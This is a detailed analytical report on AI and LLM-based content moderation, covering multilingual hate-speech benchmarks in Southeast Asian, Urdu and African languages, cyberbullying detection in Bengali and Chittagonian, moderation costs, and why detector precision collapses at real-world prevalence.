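In March 2026, Meta claimed that its newer AI systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words (Meta, 2026). The company had reported in 2025 that LLMs were among the models it was testing. By June 2026, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

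The 98% is a share of people, so it could leave out thousands of small languages. The figure may also include Quechua speakers only because they also speak Spanish. The announcement doesn't list the languages, so outsiders can't check either possibility. Even the Oversight Board's co-chairs misread the figure in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), describing it as 98% of the languages spoken by people online, which would be a far bigger achievement.

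Meta's early results mostly concern scams and sexual content. The new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. They found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta later credited LLMs with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. None of these results concerns hate speech, and Meta did not break them down by language. A nude photograph looks much the same whatever the language of its caption, so success in detecting nudity is weak evidence that the systems can detect insults in Amharic.

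Aswad and colleagues responded within days. They hoped for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in low-resource languages. They also warned that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and might not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

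The Oversight Board has since had confidential early access to Meta's LLM system. On 1 October 2026 it opened a public call for evidence, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which asks for research on low-resource languages, among other things. It plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. Until it does, or Meta releases its own figures, outsiders have to rely on tests of other models.

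### Tests in Southeast Asian languages

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of these tests. It has 22 functional tests for each of four languages, Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. One checks whether a detector recognises a threat, for instance, and another whether it avoids flagging swearing that attacks nobody.

The team started with 655 English sentence templates, for which LLMs drafted translations that native speakers corrected. The team then filled the gaps in each template with the names of groups that local experts chose using national laws. As a result, the tests cover people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers only in Thailand. Three native speakers checked each of 16,415 sentences. The team kept the 13,579 that all three labelled as intended and none found unnatural or unclear.

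They tested 12 models on these sentences and on a similar set for Singapore, which covers Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and Singlish. They also fine-tuned nine of the models on up to 5,000 labelled posts per language from existing datasets. These are some of the F1 scores out of 100. The first four columns are for models given only instructions, and the last is for Gemma, a Google model with open weights, after fine-tuning:

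| Language | o3 | Gemini | DeepSeek | Gemma | Gemma, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 89 | 85 | 74 | 80 | 82 |
| Tagalog | 83 | 79 | 66 | 77 | 80 |
| Thai | 80 | 76 | 67 | 77 | 82 |
| Vietnamese | 88 | 80 | 77 | 83 | 89 |
| Malay | 86 | 80 | 76 | 78 | 78 |
| Tamil | 86 | 81 | 68 | 78 | 81 |
| Mandarin | 83 | 75 | 67 | 77 | 65 |

Among models that were not fine-tuned, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored highest in every language. It scored higher on Tamil and Malay than on Mandarin, although the Mandarin tests are harder because they include disguised spellings. Fine-tuned Gemma beat it narrowly in Thai and Vietnamese and by three points in Singlish. A team that can't afford a large commercial model, or doesn't want to send users' posts to one, could therefore get similar results in some languages by fine-tuning a model such as Gemma on a few thousand local labels.

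Fine-tuning helped most where a model's initial score was low. Sealion, a model built for Southeast Asia, rose from 58 to 74 in Tagalog. But fine-tuning made some models worse, and Gemma lost 12 points in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suggest that some of the training sets had too few hateful posts or the wrong kinds of examples. The Tagalog posts, for instance, were all tweets about Philippine elections.

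Most models recognised open threats and slurs. They did worst on counter-speech, such as a post that quotes an insult about Muslims to condemn it. Many also misclassified sentences that negate a hateful statement. After fine-tuning, several models still did worse than chance on counter-speech in some languages. A detector with that weakness would remove posts by people arguing against hatred.

These tests probably overstate LLMs' performance somewhat. The sentences are short and unambiguous, OpenAI and Google models drafted many of the translations, and the team left out code-mixing, which is common online in the region. On a second set of 19,802 longer, more colloquial sentences, o3's score fell to 82 in Indonesian and 75 in Tagalog. Bad test sentences may explain some of that drop, because an LLM wrote them and only 72% of a checked sample met the team's standards (61% in Tagalog).

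### The same post in Urdu and in English

Kara-Isitt and colleagues asked whether a model would give a post the same label in Urdu as in English. Each model labelled about 4,500 posts, translated them into English itself, and labelled the translations:

| Model | Released | Label changed | Harmful in English, normal in Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
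| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The last column counts posts that a model passed in Urdu but flagged as hateful or offensive in English. For GPT-4o, such posts account for only about one in eight of the changes. In the rest, the model was stricter in Urdu or switched between the labels "hateful" and "offensive".

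When a label changes after translation, we can't tell which label was right, and a poor translation could have caused the change. Kara-Isitt and colleagues retested three of the models on 125 posts using Google Translate, and between 12% and 15% of labels changed, close to the rate with the models' own translations. With a weaker translation system, between 19% and 25% changed. Translation quality matters, but some of the inconsistency seems to come from the models.

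Posts in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters) and posts mixing it with English produced the fewest changes, perhaps because they share more word pieces with English. This is encouraging for code-mixing, but it is based on one dataset of each kind, and the mixed dataset was originally labelled for emotions.

### Do a few examples help?

Putting a few labelled posts in the prompt is a compromise between training a detector and giving an LLM only instructions. In *AfriHate*, five examples raised GPT-4o's average score by six points. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), examples raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 0.56 to 0.67 in Roman Urdu.

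Including examples in the prompt doesn't always help, though. Edman and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model performed better without examples than with any of the prompts they wrote that included them. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) tried various prompts in eight languages other than English and found that the best strategy differed by language, as Kara-Isitt and colleagues report. A team therefore needs some labelled Somali posts to find out which prompt works best for Somali.

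Training still gives small models a much larger boost. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared six models on Roman Urdu, including Mistral-7B and mBERT. Fine-tuning beat instructions alone for all six, and the best F1 was 0.94. In one test on an English dataset, Edman and colleagues' model scored 60 with instructions alone and 81 after training on many datasets, including that one. It still scored 78 when they left that dataset out of the training, so most of the gain came from training on similar tasks.

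*On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that open models performed well in Danish, which has about six million speakers, after very little fine-tuning. But the study used balanced test sets, and hate speech makes up a far smaller share of real feeds.

The evidence from small models is more relevant to a university team with one graphics processor than to Meta. Large models need less local data, as o3's scores show, but GPT-4o still scored lower than the best fine-tuned models in *AfriHate*.

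### Open safety classifiers

Several developers have released open-weight safety classifiers, which anyone can download and run. Most check conversations with AI chatbots for harmful content, but a platform could adapt one to check posts. The developers' counts of supported languages need careful reading, as Meta's does.

PolyGuard, for example, comes with a test set in 17 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a newer classifier, lists them as Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. None is an African language. Much of the test set is machine-translated English checked by people, and HaloGuard's multilingual data also began as English. A classifier can do well on such a test without ever being exposed to an insult that exists only in Thai.

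*CREST* (2025) describes a classifier for 100 languages. Its developers grouped the languages into clusters, chose one or two well-resourced languages from each, and translated their safety data into those 13 languages. For the other 87, the classifier relies on cross-lingual transfer, which has the problems that Nozza and others found.

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) examined this question in ten African languages in *UbuntuGuard*. They started from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers from chatbots. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules. Two other LLMs wrote pairs of conversations, one in which the chatbot obeyed the rules and one in which it broke them. The team used Google Translate to translate everything into languages such as Akan, Ewe, Hausa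 and Zulu, and discarded poor translations.

They then gave 15 open models a policy and a conversation and asked whether the chatbot had broken the rules. Here are the F1 scores for seven of them:

| Model | Released | All in English | African conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 2025 | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 2025 | 87 | 70 | 67 |
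| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 2025 | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 2025 | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 99 | 88 | 77 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 2025 | 98 | 83 | 81 |

The first three models are safety classifiers with fixed categories, so their low scores in English are partly due to a mismatch between those categories and the policies. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are safety classifiers that can apply any policy a user writes, and the last two are general-purpose LLMs. These four models were nearly perfect in English, but lost between 11 and 15 points when only the conversation was in an African language.

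Eleven of the 15 models did worse when the policy was translated as well, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost another 30 points. Platforms might therefore do best to give the model their rules in English. However, the policies were translated by machine, and most of the Igbo and Nyanja translations were too poor for the team to use, so carefully written local policies might work better.

The averages hide differences between languages. When everything was in the local language, some of the models got 24% of Swahili conversations wrong and 44% of Nyanja ones, though there were only 39 Nyanja conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues think larger models cope better because they saw more languages in training, but that size can't fully replace safety data written by local experts. The test conversations were invented exchanges with a chatbot, mostly about subjects such as health and education,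 so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models detect hateful posts.

The newest models in these comparisons are from autumn 2025. There seem to be no published tests of leading models from late 2026 on hate speech in low-resource languages. General-purpose models have improved a great deal in the past year, so the best scores here probably understate what a company could achieve now. It is not known how much they have improved in Tagalog or Ewe.

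### What it costs to check every post

LLMs cost substantially more per post than small trained detectors, as *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) points out. LLMs are usually much larger, and they must process the moderation policy along with each post, although software can store and reuse some of that work.

Small differences in the price of checking each post matter on a large platform. People produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Checking 200 billion items a quarter would cost $20 million at a hundredth of a cent each, and $200 million at a tenth of a cent. Posts in languages like Kinyarwanda may cost more to check than English posts of the same length, because tokenisers tend to split text in these languages into more pieces.

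A platform can save money by running a cheap detector on everything and passing only suspicious posts to the LLM. This works well in English, but in Hausa a weak first detector would miss many hateful posts, which would then never reach the LLM. The platform could instead have the LLM label a large batch of Hausa posts and train a small detector on the results. That needs no human labels, but the small detector would also learn the LLM's mistakes.

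### Answers that change with the wording

An LLM's answers depend on how the question is worded. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that changing only the label words moved macro F1 by several points, according to *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*. Melis and colleagues (2025) found that the wording of the definition also significantly affects results, as Kara-Isitt and colleagues note.

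Different LLMs also disagree. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* reports that Fasching and Lelkes found substantial inconsistencies between the decisions of LLM-based moderation systems. A post might stay up on one platform and be removed from another with almost identical rules because the companies chose different models.

Trained detectors make inconsistent decisions too, but a team that keeps a copy of its detector can still run the same one next year. The provider of a hosted LLM may update or withdraw it. While Kara-Isitt and colleagues were revising their paper, the services they had used for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 stopped offering those models, so they had to leave both out of the retest with other translations. A platform that switches models or rewrites its policy needs to measure accuracy again in every language.

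### Labels for checking

To measure an LLM's precision in Hausa, a platform has to ask Hausa speakers which of the flagged posts are really hateful. This takes far fewer labels than training a detector. If p is the precision in a random sample of n flagged posts, the margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If precision is 0.80, checking 100 flagged posts gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and checking 400 gives about four. A few speakers could label 400 posts in days. Measuring recall takes more work because someone also has to search the unflagged posts for hateful ones the LLM missed. The team would need a separate set of labelled posts for choosing between prompts, because testing a prompt on the same posts used to choose it overstates its performance.

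The labels also have to be accurate. In the Urdu study, the original annotators had marked 1,216 posts as hateful, more than a fifth of the posts, but all five LLMs classified them as normal. The models may have missed many hateful posts. The labels may also be wrong, because the researchers had converted several datasets to a common set of labels, and one post marked as hateful in a pilot defended a religious minority. Nobody has yet reviewed the 1,216 posts. Agreement among the five LLMs doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

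Before deploying a system, Meta tests it by comparing its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. This is a reasonable standard in Spanish, but a poor one in Igbo if the reviewers work from machine translation, as they would have done with the Nigerian video, because a system could then score well by making the same mistakes as the reviewers.

Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how common violations are. Human measurements have problems too. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, mainly because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. But if similar models both remove hate speech and estimate how much remains, a Sinhala slur that neither detects will also be missing from the published figures. Regular checks by Sinhala speakers on a random sample of posts would show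 what the models miss.

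## Does cyberbullying need a different kind of detector?

A good cyberbullying detector has to analyse whole conversations, because repetition and unequal power are rarely visible in a single post. However, Huang, Zhu and colleagues note in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026) that many computing studies treat bullying as offensive content in single posts. A detector built that way counts one insult between strangers as bullying and fails to detect when someone is excluded for a month without offensive posts.

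The confusion is common in research on low-resource languages. Mahmud, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2023) reviewed 76 papers in *Cyberbullying Detection for Low-resource Languages and Dialects* and listed poor definition of the problem among the most frequent faults. The confusion still appears in *Cyberbullying Detection in Hinglish Text Using MURIL and Explainable AI* (2025), which uses six datasets. The largest has 61,771 entries, labelled only as hateful or not.

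### How harmless messages add up

Suppose Rima, a 13-year-old in Chittagong, asks in her class's group chat whether she can join a table at lunch. On Monday a popular boy posts a photo of the table with the caption "all full". On Tuesday he posts a photo of an empty chair with the same caption, and five classmates add laughing faces. On Wednesday Rima asks about the homework. Nobody answers, and someone writes "did anyone hear something?" By Friday "all full" appears every time she posts. She finally writes "shut up, you idiots".

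A detector that scores each message separately would probably score "all full" near zero all week and might flag only Rima, so a school that received the alert would look at the wrong child. Victims often use offensive words to defend themselves, as Yi and Zubiaga (2022) point out in *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media*, a review of 10 datasets and 55 detection models.

To detect cyberbullying accurately, software needs data on who wrote each message, whom it was about, what came before it and how often the same thing had happened. Differences in power are harder to represent. Yi and Zubiaga give the example of a popular user abusing less popular ones. Follower counts might show who is popular on Instagram, but nothing in a class chat records who is popular at school.

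People also change roles. *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram* (2025) labels comments by role and shows one user as an aggressive defender, an aggressive victim and a non-aggressive victim in the same thread. A detector that marked that user as a bully after one angry comment would misclassify the user's other comments.

### Scoring a whole conversation

The unit of analysis is a session, usually a post with its comments, their authors and their times. Annotators read the whole session and give it one label. The two most widely used datasets date from 2015 and come from Instagram and Vine, a defunct video-sharing site. Their creators kept only sessions with at least 15 comments, so that annotators had enough material to judge repetition. Five people labelled each session.

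A typical session model converts words into numbers, combines them into a representation of each comment, and then combines the comments into a representation of the session. It learns which comments matter most. Some models also use the time between comments, because bullying comments tend to follow one another quickly, according to *Improving Cyberbully Detection with User Interaction* (2020). Others represent who replies to whom as a network.

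A simpler option is to join the comments together and fine-tune an ordinary language model on them. This worked well for Yi and Zubiaga, whose RoBERTa model had a macro F1 of 85 out of 100 on Instagram and 89 on Vine. XBully, which was designed for the task and also uses images and other data, had 88 and 80. The Vine test set contained only about 194 sessions, so small differences there mean little.

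Precision and recall work as before, except that each session counts once. Neither measures how early the bullying is detected, so a detector that recognises it at the hundredth comment scores as well as one that recognises it at the tenth, although the delay would matter a great deal to Rima.

It is tempting to skip session models and simply count how many messages a single-post detector flags. Suppose that detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and the system reports any conversation with two flags. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reports a friendly chat of 100 messages is:

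1 − 0.98^100 − 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^99 ≈ 0.60

Requiring five flags reduces this to about 5%, but then a bully can send four recognisable insults without triggering a report. Neither rule would help Rima, because the detector never flags "all full". Errors also aren't really independent, so friends who swear at each other affectionately would trigger reports constantly. A model given the whole exchange can at least learn that the teasing is mutual.

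### Why conversations are so hard to collect

Only three of the ten public datasets that Yi and Zubiaga examined both contained whole sessions and used a rigorous definition of bullying. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *SCCD* that session-level research has concentrated on English. They built what they describe as the first open Chinese dataset for cyberbullying, with 677 sessions and about 39,000 comments from the social network Weibo.

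Their labels show how far hostile comments and bullying can come apart. Annotators judged 354 sessions to be bullying, and even in those, 61% of the comments were harmless. Another 425 comments had bullying labels but appeared in sessions that the annotators did not consider bullying overall. (The dataset isn't purely about bullying either, since many of the labelled comments attack groups, such as people from Henan province.)

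Chinese is not a low-resource language, so the team could use Doubao, a Chinese LLM, to label most of the comments. Once people had checked a sample of its labels and found at least 90% correct, Doubao labelled the rest of the session. A team working in Chittagonian would probably not find an LLM that labels the language as accurately. The bullying sessions averaged 68 comments each, so labelling 5,000 comments by hand would produce fewer than 75 sessions of that length.

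Privacy is a further obstacle because law and research ethics restrict access to conversations between children, the most relevant data, as Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*. Role play is one way round this. In the dataset they use, teenagers played the victim, the bully or supporters of either side in invented situations, such as a shy boy inviting classmates to his ballet performance.

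Another way is to have LLMs write the conversations. Kazemi and colleagues compared the role plays with dialogues written by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3. All three models reproduced the broad pattern of bullies dominating victims, but GPT-4o toned down the abuse, Grok-2 exaggerated it, and Llama, which came closest overall, blurred the differences between roles. These comparisons were in English, and a model trained on little Chittagonian slang would presumably do worse in that language. A detector trained on its dialogues could then learn patterns of bullying that Chittagonian-speaking children don't experience.

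### Bengali and Chittagonian

*BenCoDiC* (Hoque, Deb Nath and colleagues, 2026), a large new Bengali dataset, still labels comments one at a time. It contains 50,250 captions, comments and replies from 100 YouTube videos about Bangladeshi politics. Fifty-one students labelled them in groups of three, and three lecturers then reviewed every label. The lecturers had a high agreement score of 0.86, but they could see the students' majority label before choosing their own.

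The team's definition of bullying requires a target but not repetition or unequal power, because those are hard to establish online. Groups and organisations are the targets in half of the texts labelled as bullying, and many of the individual targets are political leaders. Someone who calls a party leader a traitor under a news video usually has less power than the leader. Much of this material is political abuse or rude criticism, so a detector trained on it would be a poor tool for schools, and a government could easily use it to find its critics.

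The labels take context into account. "So much hunger" counts as bullying because it appears under a caption in which a politician calls for a transfer of power, and "Agree" counts when it answers a comment saying that some people have no shame. Yet giving this context to BanglaBERT, a language model for Bengali, raised macro F1 only from 82.8 to 83.5. With or without context, the model classified "Jatiya Party is the best" as bullying. The context included the video's caption and, for replies, the comment above, but nothing the commenter had written earlier, so the small gain is weak evidence of how much a full history would help.

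Hoque and colleagues also tested the free versions of five chatbots as annotators on 500 texts. Their accuracy ranged from 69% (Perplexity) to 80% (Grok 3), below the 90% the team had required. If the sample resembled the full dataset, labelling every text as bullying would have been right about 60% of the time. Grok 3 dates from early 2025 and the paid versions may have been better, so current models could well be more accurate.

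Mahmud and colleagues hand-collected 5,100 posts in Chittagonian, which speakers of standard Bengali can't readily understand. Three native speakers labelled 2,610 of them as bullying and agreed on about 96% of labels. Such high agreement is unusual, but the category was very broad. It included vulgar remarks aimed at nobody, and one example of bullying in the guidelines is a post accusing a minister of using corrupt money to get rich in Canada. Such an accusation might be true there, and posting it is closer to whistleblowing than to bullying.

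BanglaBERT scored an F1 of 0.94 on this dataset, but the results for some simpler models in the same paper are a reason for caution. Logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, had an accuracy and a precision of exactly 0.8438, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.92, which is only possible if it flagged every post. The scores in that table also fit a test set of 64 posts, 54 of them bullying, rather than the 1,517 that the paper describes. On the larger set, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.78. BanglaBERT's score is therefore much less impressive if it comes from the 64 posts than if it comes from the 1,517.

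Accuracy can overstate how well a detector works when bullying is rare. One earlier study in the review, by Akhter and colleagues (2018), reported 97% accuracy on 2,400 Bengali posts, but only 10% of them were bullying, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been 90% accurate.

A perfect score on either dataset would show only that the software agrees with the annotators about individual texts, not that it could recognise a week of "all full". The datasets also seem to contain little bullying among children. Mahmud and colleagues excluded posts by under-18s to protect them, although they cite a report that most online abusers in Bangladesh are 16 or 17. The Bengali comments all come from discussions of political news.

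Dialects remain a problem even for insults. The Bengali word *bal*, "hair", can be acceptable in conversation in parts of West Bengal but is vulgar in Bangladesh, so one label can't suit both places. A review of Arabic research, *Arabic Cyberbullying Detection*, also reports scarce datasets, uneven coverage of dialects and subjective labels. Newer dialect data may help indirectly. *BanglaDial-Abuse* (2026) contains abusive text in regional dialects, including Chittagong's, but is meant to train software to identify the dialect.

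### Chats that platforms can't see

Rima's classmates could exclude her in a WhatsApp group, post about her on Instagram and remove her from their team in a game on the same evening. No single company would see the whole sequence. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so the company can't read them unless someone in the chat reports them. Many players talk aloud in games, but a text detector can't process speech, and removing a player from a team may involve no words.

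Most research data come from places that are easier to reach than closed groups. Only 8% of the Chittagonian posts came from the messaging apps WhatsApp and Imo, and the researchers collected them as separate messages. A detector may therefore perform worst in closed groups, where whether a message is cruel depends most on the relationships between members.

Software on the child's phone could read encrypted messages from several apps, because the phone has to decrypt them for display. The best argument for installing it is that adults often don't find out about the bullying otherwise. Mahmud and colleagues describe a Canadian study of 177 seventh-graders in which fewer than 35% of witnesses told an adult. More than 40% of victims didn't know who was bullying them, so they probably couldn't have told an adult who it was.

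But the same software would read everything else the child writes, including messages about sexuality, religion or violence at home. An alert sent to a violent parent could put the child in danger. The software would also read messages from friends who never agreed to be monitored. Some children would move to another app or stop confiding in anyone, which would make them less safe. If the detector were weak, families would give up this privacy and receive alerts mostly about friendly swearing.

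The balance depends heavily on who receives the alert. A phone could check messages without sending them anywhere and show the child a warning with an offer of help. That protects privacy much better than sending a copy to parents or the school, but a frightened child may ignore it. Parents have a stronger case for seeing alerts about an eight-year-old than about a sixteen-year-old, and a credible threat of violence may justify telling an adult at any age. For most Chittagonian-speaking families, the choice is probably still theoretical, because a detector that misses exclusion and flags complaints about ministers isn't good enough for any of these uses.

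### Does detection reduce bullying?

The Bengali, Chittagonian and Chinese projects measured how well software reproduced people's labels, but none tested whether using the software reduced bullying. A correct alert helps only if somebody responds to it well, and a clumsy response from a school might lead to retaliation.

A prompt that asks people to reconsider before they post doesn't require an adult to step in or anyone to file a report. *Thinking before posting?* (Van Royen et al., 2017) explores using such a "reflective message" to reduce harassment on social networks. An unnecessary prompt does little harm, because the user can dismiss it and post anyway, so prompts are a sensible first use for a mediocre Bengali detector. They would do least about deliberate bullying, because a bully can also dismiss the prompt or reword the message until no prompt appears.

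A convincing trial would introduce the prompts in randomly chosen schools, then ask pupils in those schools and the others whether anyone had bullied them. Counting flagged messages wouldn't be enough, because the count would also fall if pupils switched from insults to phrases like "all full".

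## How accurate are detectors on ordinary posts?

Detectors are much less accurate on ordinary posts than on the collections researchers usually test them with, mainly because hate speech is rarer there. In many test sets, 10% to 50% of posts are hateful, compared with usually less than 1% on an ordinary feed. Even a detector that seldom flags harmless posts can raise mostly false alarms on such a feed, because almost all the posts it checks are harmless.

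### False alarms in a million posts

Precision depends on recall (r), the false positive rate (f) and prevalence (p), which is the share of all posts that are hateful:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here rp is the share of all posts that are hateful and flagged, and f(1 − p) is the share that are harmless and flagged. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half hateful, its precision is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01), or about 98%.

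For an ordinary feed, 0.3% is a realistic prevalence. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found that 0.29% of tweets broke Twitter's rule against hate speech, on average across eight languages. This is how the same detector would handle a million posts of each kind:

| | Test set, half hateful | Ordinary feed, 0.3% hateful |
|---|---|---|
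| Hateful posts | 500,000 | 3,000 |
| Hateful, flagged | 400,000 | 2,400 |
| Harmless, flagged | 10,000 | 19,940 |
| All flagged posts | 410,000 | 22,340 |
| Precision | 98% | 11% |

On the ordinary feed, almost nine in ten flags are wrong. Catching every hateful post would raise precision only to 13%. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more, but it would have to fall from 2% to 0.24% for half the flags to be right, and to about 0.027%, or one in 3,700 harmless posts, for 90% to be right. A test set with 1,000 harmless posts is too small to measure a rate that low.

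The calculation assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rates on test posts as on a real feed, which is unlikely. Researchers often collect test posts by searching for insults and slurs, so even the harmless ones tend to be harder to judge than ordinary posts. The false positive rate may therefore be lower on a real feed. Recall may be lower too, because people express hatred in many ways that a keyword search doesn't find. Researchers would have to label randomly chosen posts from the feed to measure the true rates.

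### One day on Twitter

For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with all public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, about 375 million. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English, 240,000 in all. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, with rates from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The average is higher than 0.29% partly because *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", which Twitter's rule didn't cover.

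The team then tested publicly available detectors, including Perspective's score for "identity attacks" and up to five of the most downloaded open-source detectors for each language. Average precision was 87.2% on functional tests, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Part of that fall comes from the measure. About 70% of the functional tests are hateful, so a detector that ranked posts at random would score about 70% on them, compared with 0.7% on the random tweets. The detectors did about 13 times better than chance on the random tweets, but only slightly better than chance on the functional tests. They could rank tweets by hatefulness to some extent, but not nearly well enough for a platform to delete everything they flagged.

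The 9.4% also includes some poor detectors. These are the results for the best one in each sample, as average precision in per cent:

| Sample | Best detector | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Perspective | 40.1 | 37.7 ± 6.0 |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9 | 34.1 ± 6.2 |
| German | Open-source | 64.3 | 19.3 ± 5.0 |
| Portuguese | Perspective | 30.9 | 14.5 ± 6.9 |
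| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5 | 11.1 ± 5.9 |
| Arabic | Perspective | 18.7 | 10.2 ± 5.6 |
| English | Perspective | 58.9 | 10.1 ± 3.5 |
| Turkish | Perspective | 31.4 | 6.5 ± 3.8 |
| India | Perspective | 61.9 | 42.9 ± 5.8 |
| Nigeria | Open-source | 65.7 | 30.9 ± 1.3 |
| United States | Perspective | 58.9 | 12.3 ± 3.4 |
| Kenya | Perspective | 31.6 | 9.1 ± 6.1 |

(The paper's detailed results give 52.9 instead of 58.9 for English and the United States. The margin for Nigeria looks too small for a sample with only about 60 hateful tweets.)

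The best detectors averaged about 20% on random tweets. No threshold brought both precision and recall above 50% in any of the 12 samples, and the highest F1 score was 0.47, in India.

The five European languages averaged 23.1% and the three non-European ones 9.3%. French and Spanish account for most of the gap, because English did no better than Arabic or Indonesian despite having more labelled posts than any other language. Turkish came last, probably in part because Perspective doesn't support it. Differences in prevalence also distort the comparison. India scored high partly because it had several times as many hateful tweets to find as Kenya.

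Tonneau and colleagues also tried two small LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, which did worse than the best trained detector in nearly every sample. The test was hard for them because the prompt didn't define hate, and because each tweet's score was the share of a model's three answers that were "hateful", which allowed only four scores and left many tweets tied. But other studies had similar results. Ghorbanpour (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, found that prompted LLMs trailed fine-tuned models on most real-world test sets but did better on functional tests. GPT-5.1, a much larger and newer model, found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. The leading models of late 2026 may do better, but a model that wrongly flags one harmless post in 100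 will still produce mostly false alarms, because hateful posts are so rare.

### Insults, quotations and missing context

Many of the false alarms were offensive posts, whose insults share much of their vocabulary with hate speech. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking in the Arabic, English and Portuguese samples, and in those from the United States and Kenya.

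Mistaking insults for hate is a bigger problem on a real feed than in a typical test set, because insults are much more common than hate. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. At the Portuguese ratio, a detector that wrongly flags one offensive tweet in 20 raises nearly as many false alarms as there are hateful tweets.

Some neutral tweets also scored highly. One asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans", which quotes hate without endorsing it. Another said "emigration is a catastrophy", which would have been an attack on immigrants if the first word had been "immigration", only a few letters different. Others, mostly replies, might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the conversation. Even a better detector would need that context, which the researchers didn't have but platforms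 do.

Tonneau and colleagues also studied the hateful tweets that detectors missed, counting a tweet as missed if its score fell outside the top 1%. Attacks on political groups made up a larger share of missed tweets than of all hateful tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and the same was true of attacks based on gender in seven. Detectors were better at finding attacks based on religion and race. They tended to miss tweets on which the annotators had disagreed.

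Because hateful tweets are rare, a few labeling mistakes can also distort a detector's score. Suppose the majority of annotators wrongly marked one harmless tweet in 1,000 as hateful. A sample of 20,000 would then include about 20 mistakes alongside roughly 140 hateful tweets, and a detector that correctly classified those 20 as harmless would score lower. All three annotators agreed on 93% of tweets, but most tweets were plainly harmless, so this agreement is weak evidence that the hateful labels are reliable.

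### More data or the right targets?

Because the detectors had difficulty with political hate, Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets of hate in academic datasets with those on Twitter. For each sample, they listed the share of datasets that cover each kind of target (religion, gender, politics and so on) and the share of hateful tweets aimed at it. They then scored how closely the two lists matched, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical proportions).

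Detectors did better where the types of hate covered by datasets more closely matched those in actual tweets (correlation 0.76). Performance had no significant correlation with the number of labelled posts (−0.47). In India, 41% of hateful tweets were about religion, mostly attacks on Muslims, and Indian datasets cover religion well. In English and in the United States, much of the hate was political, which English datasets largely ignore despite their large number.

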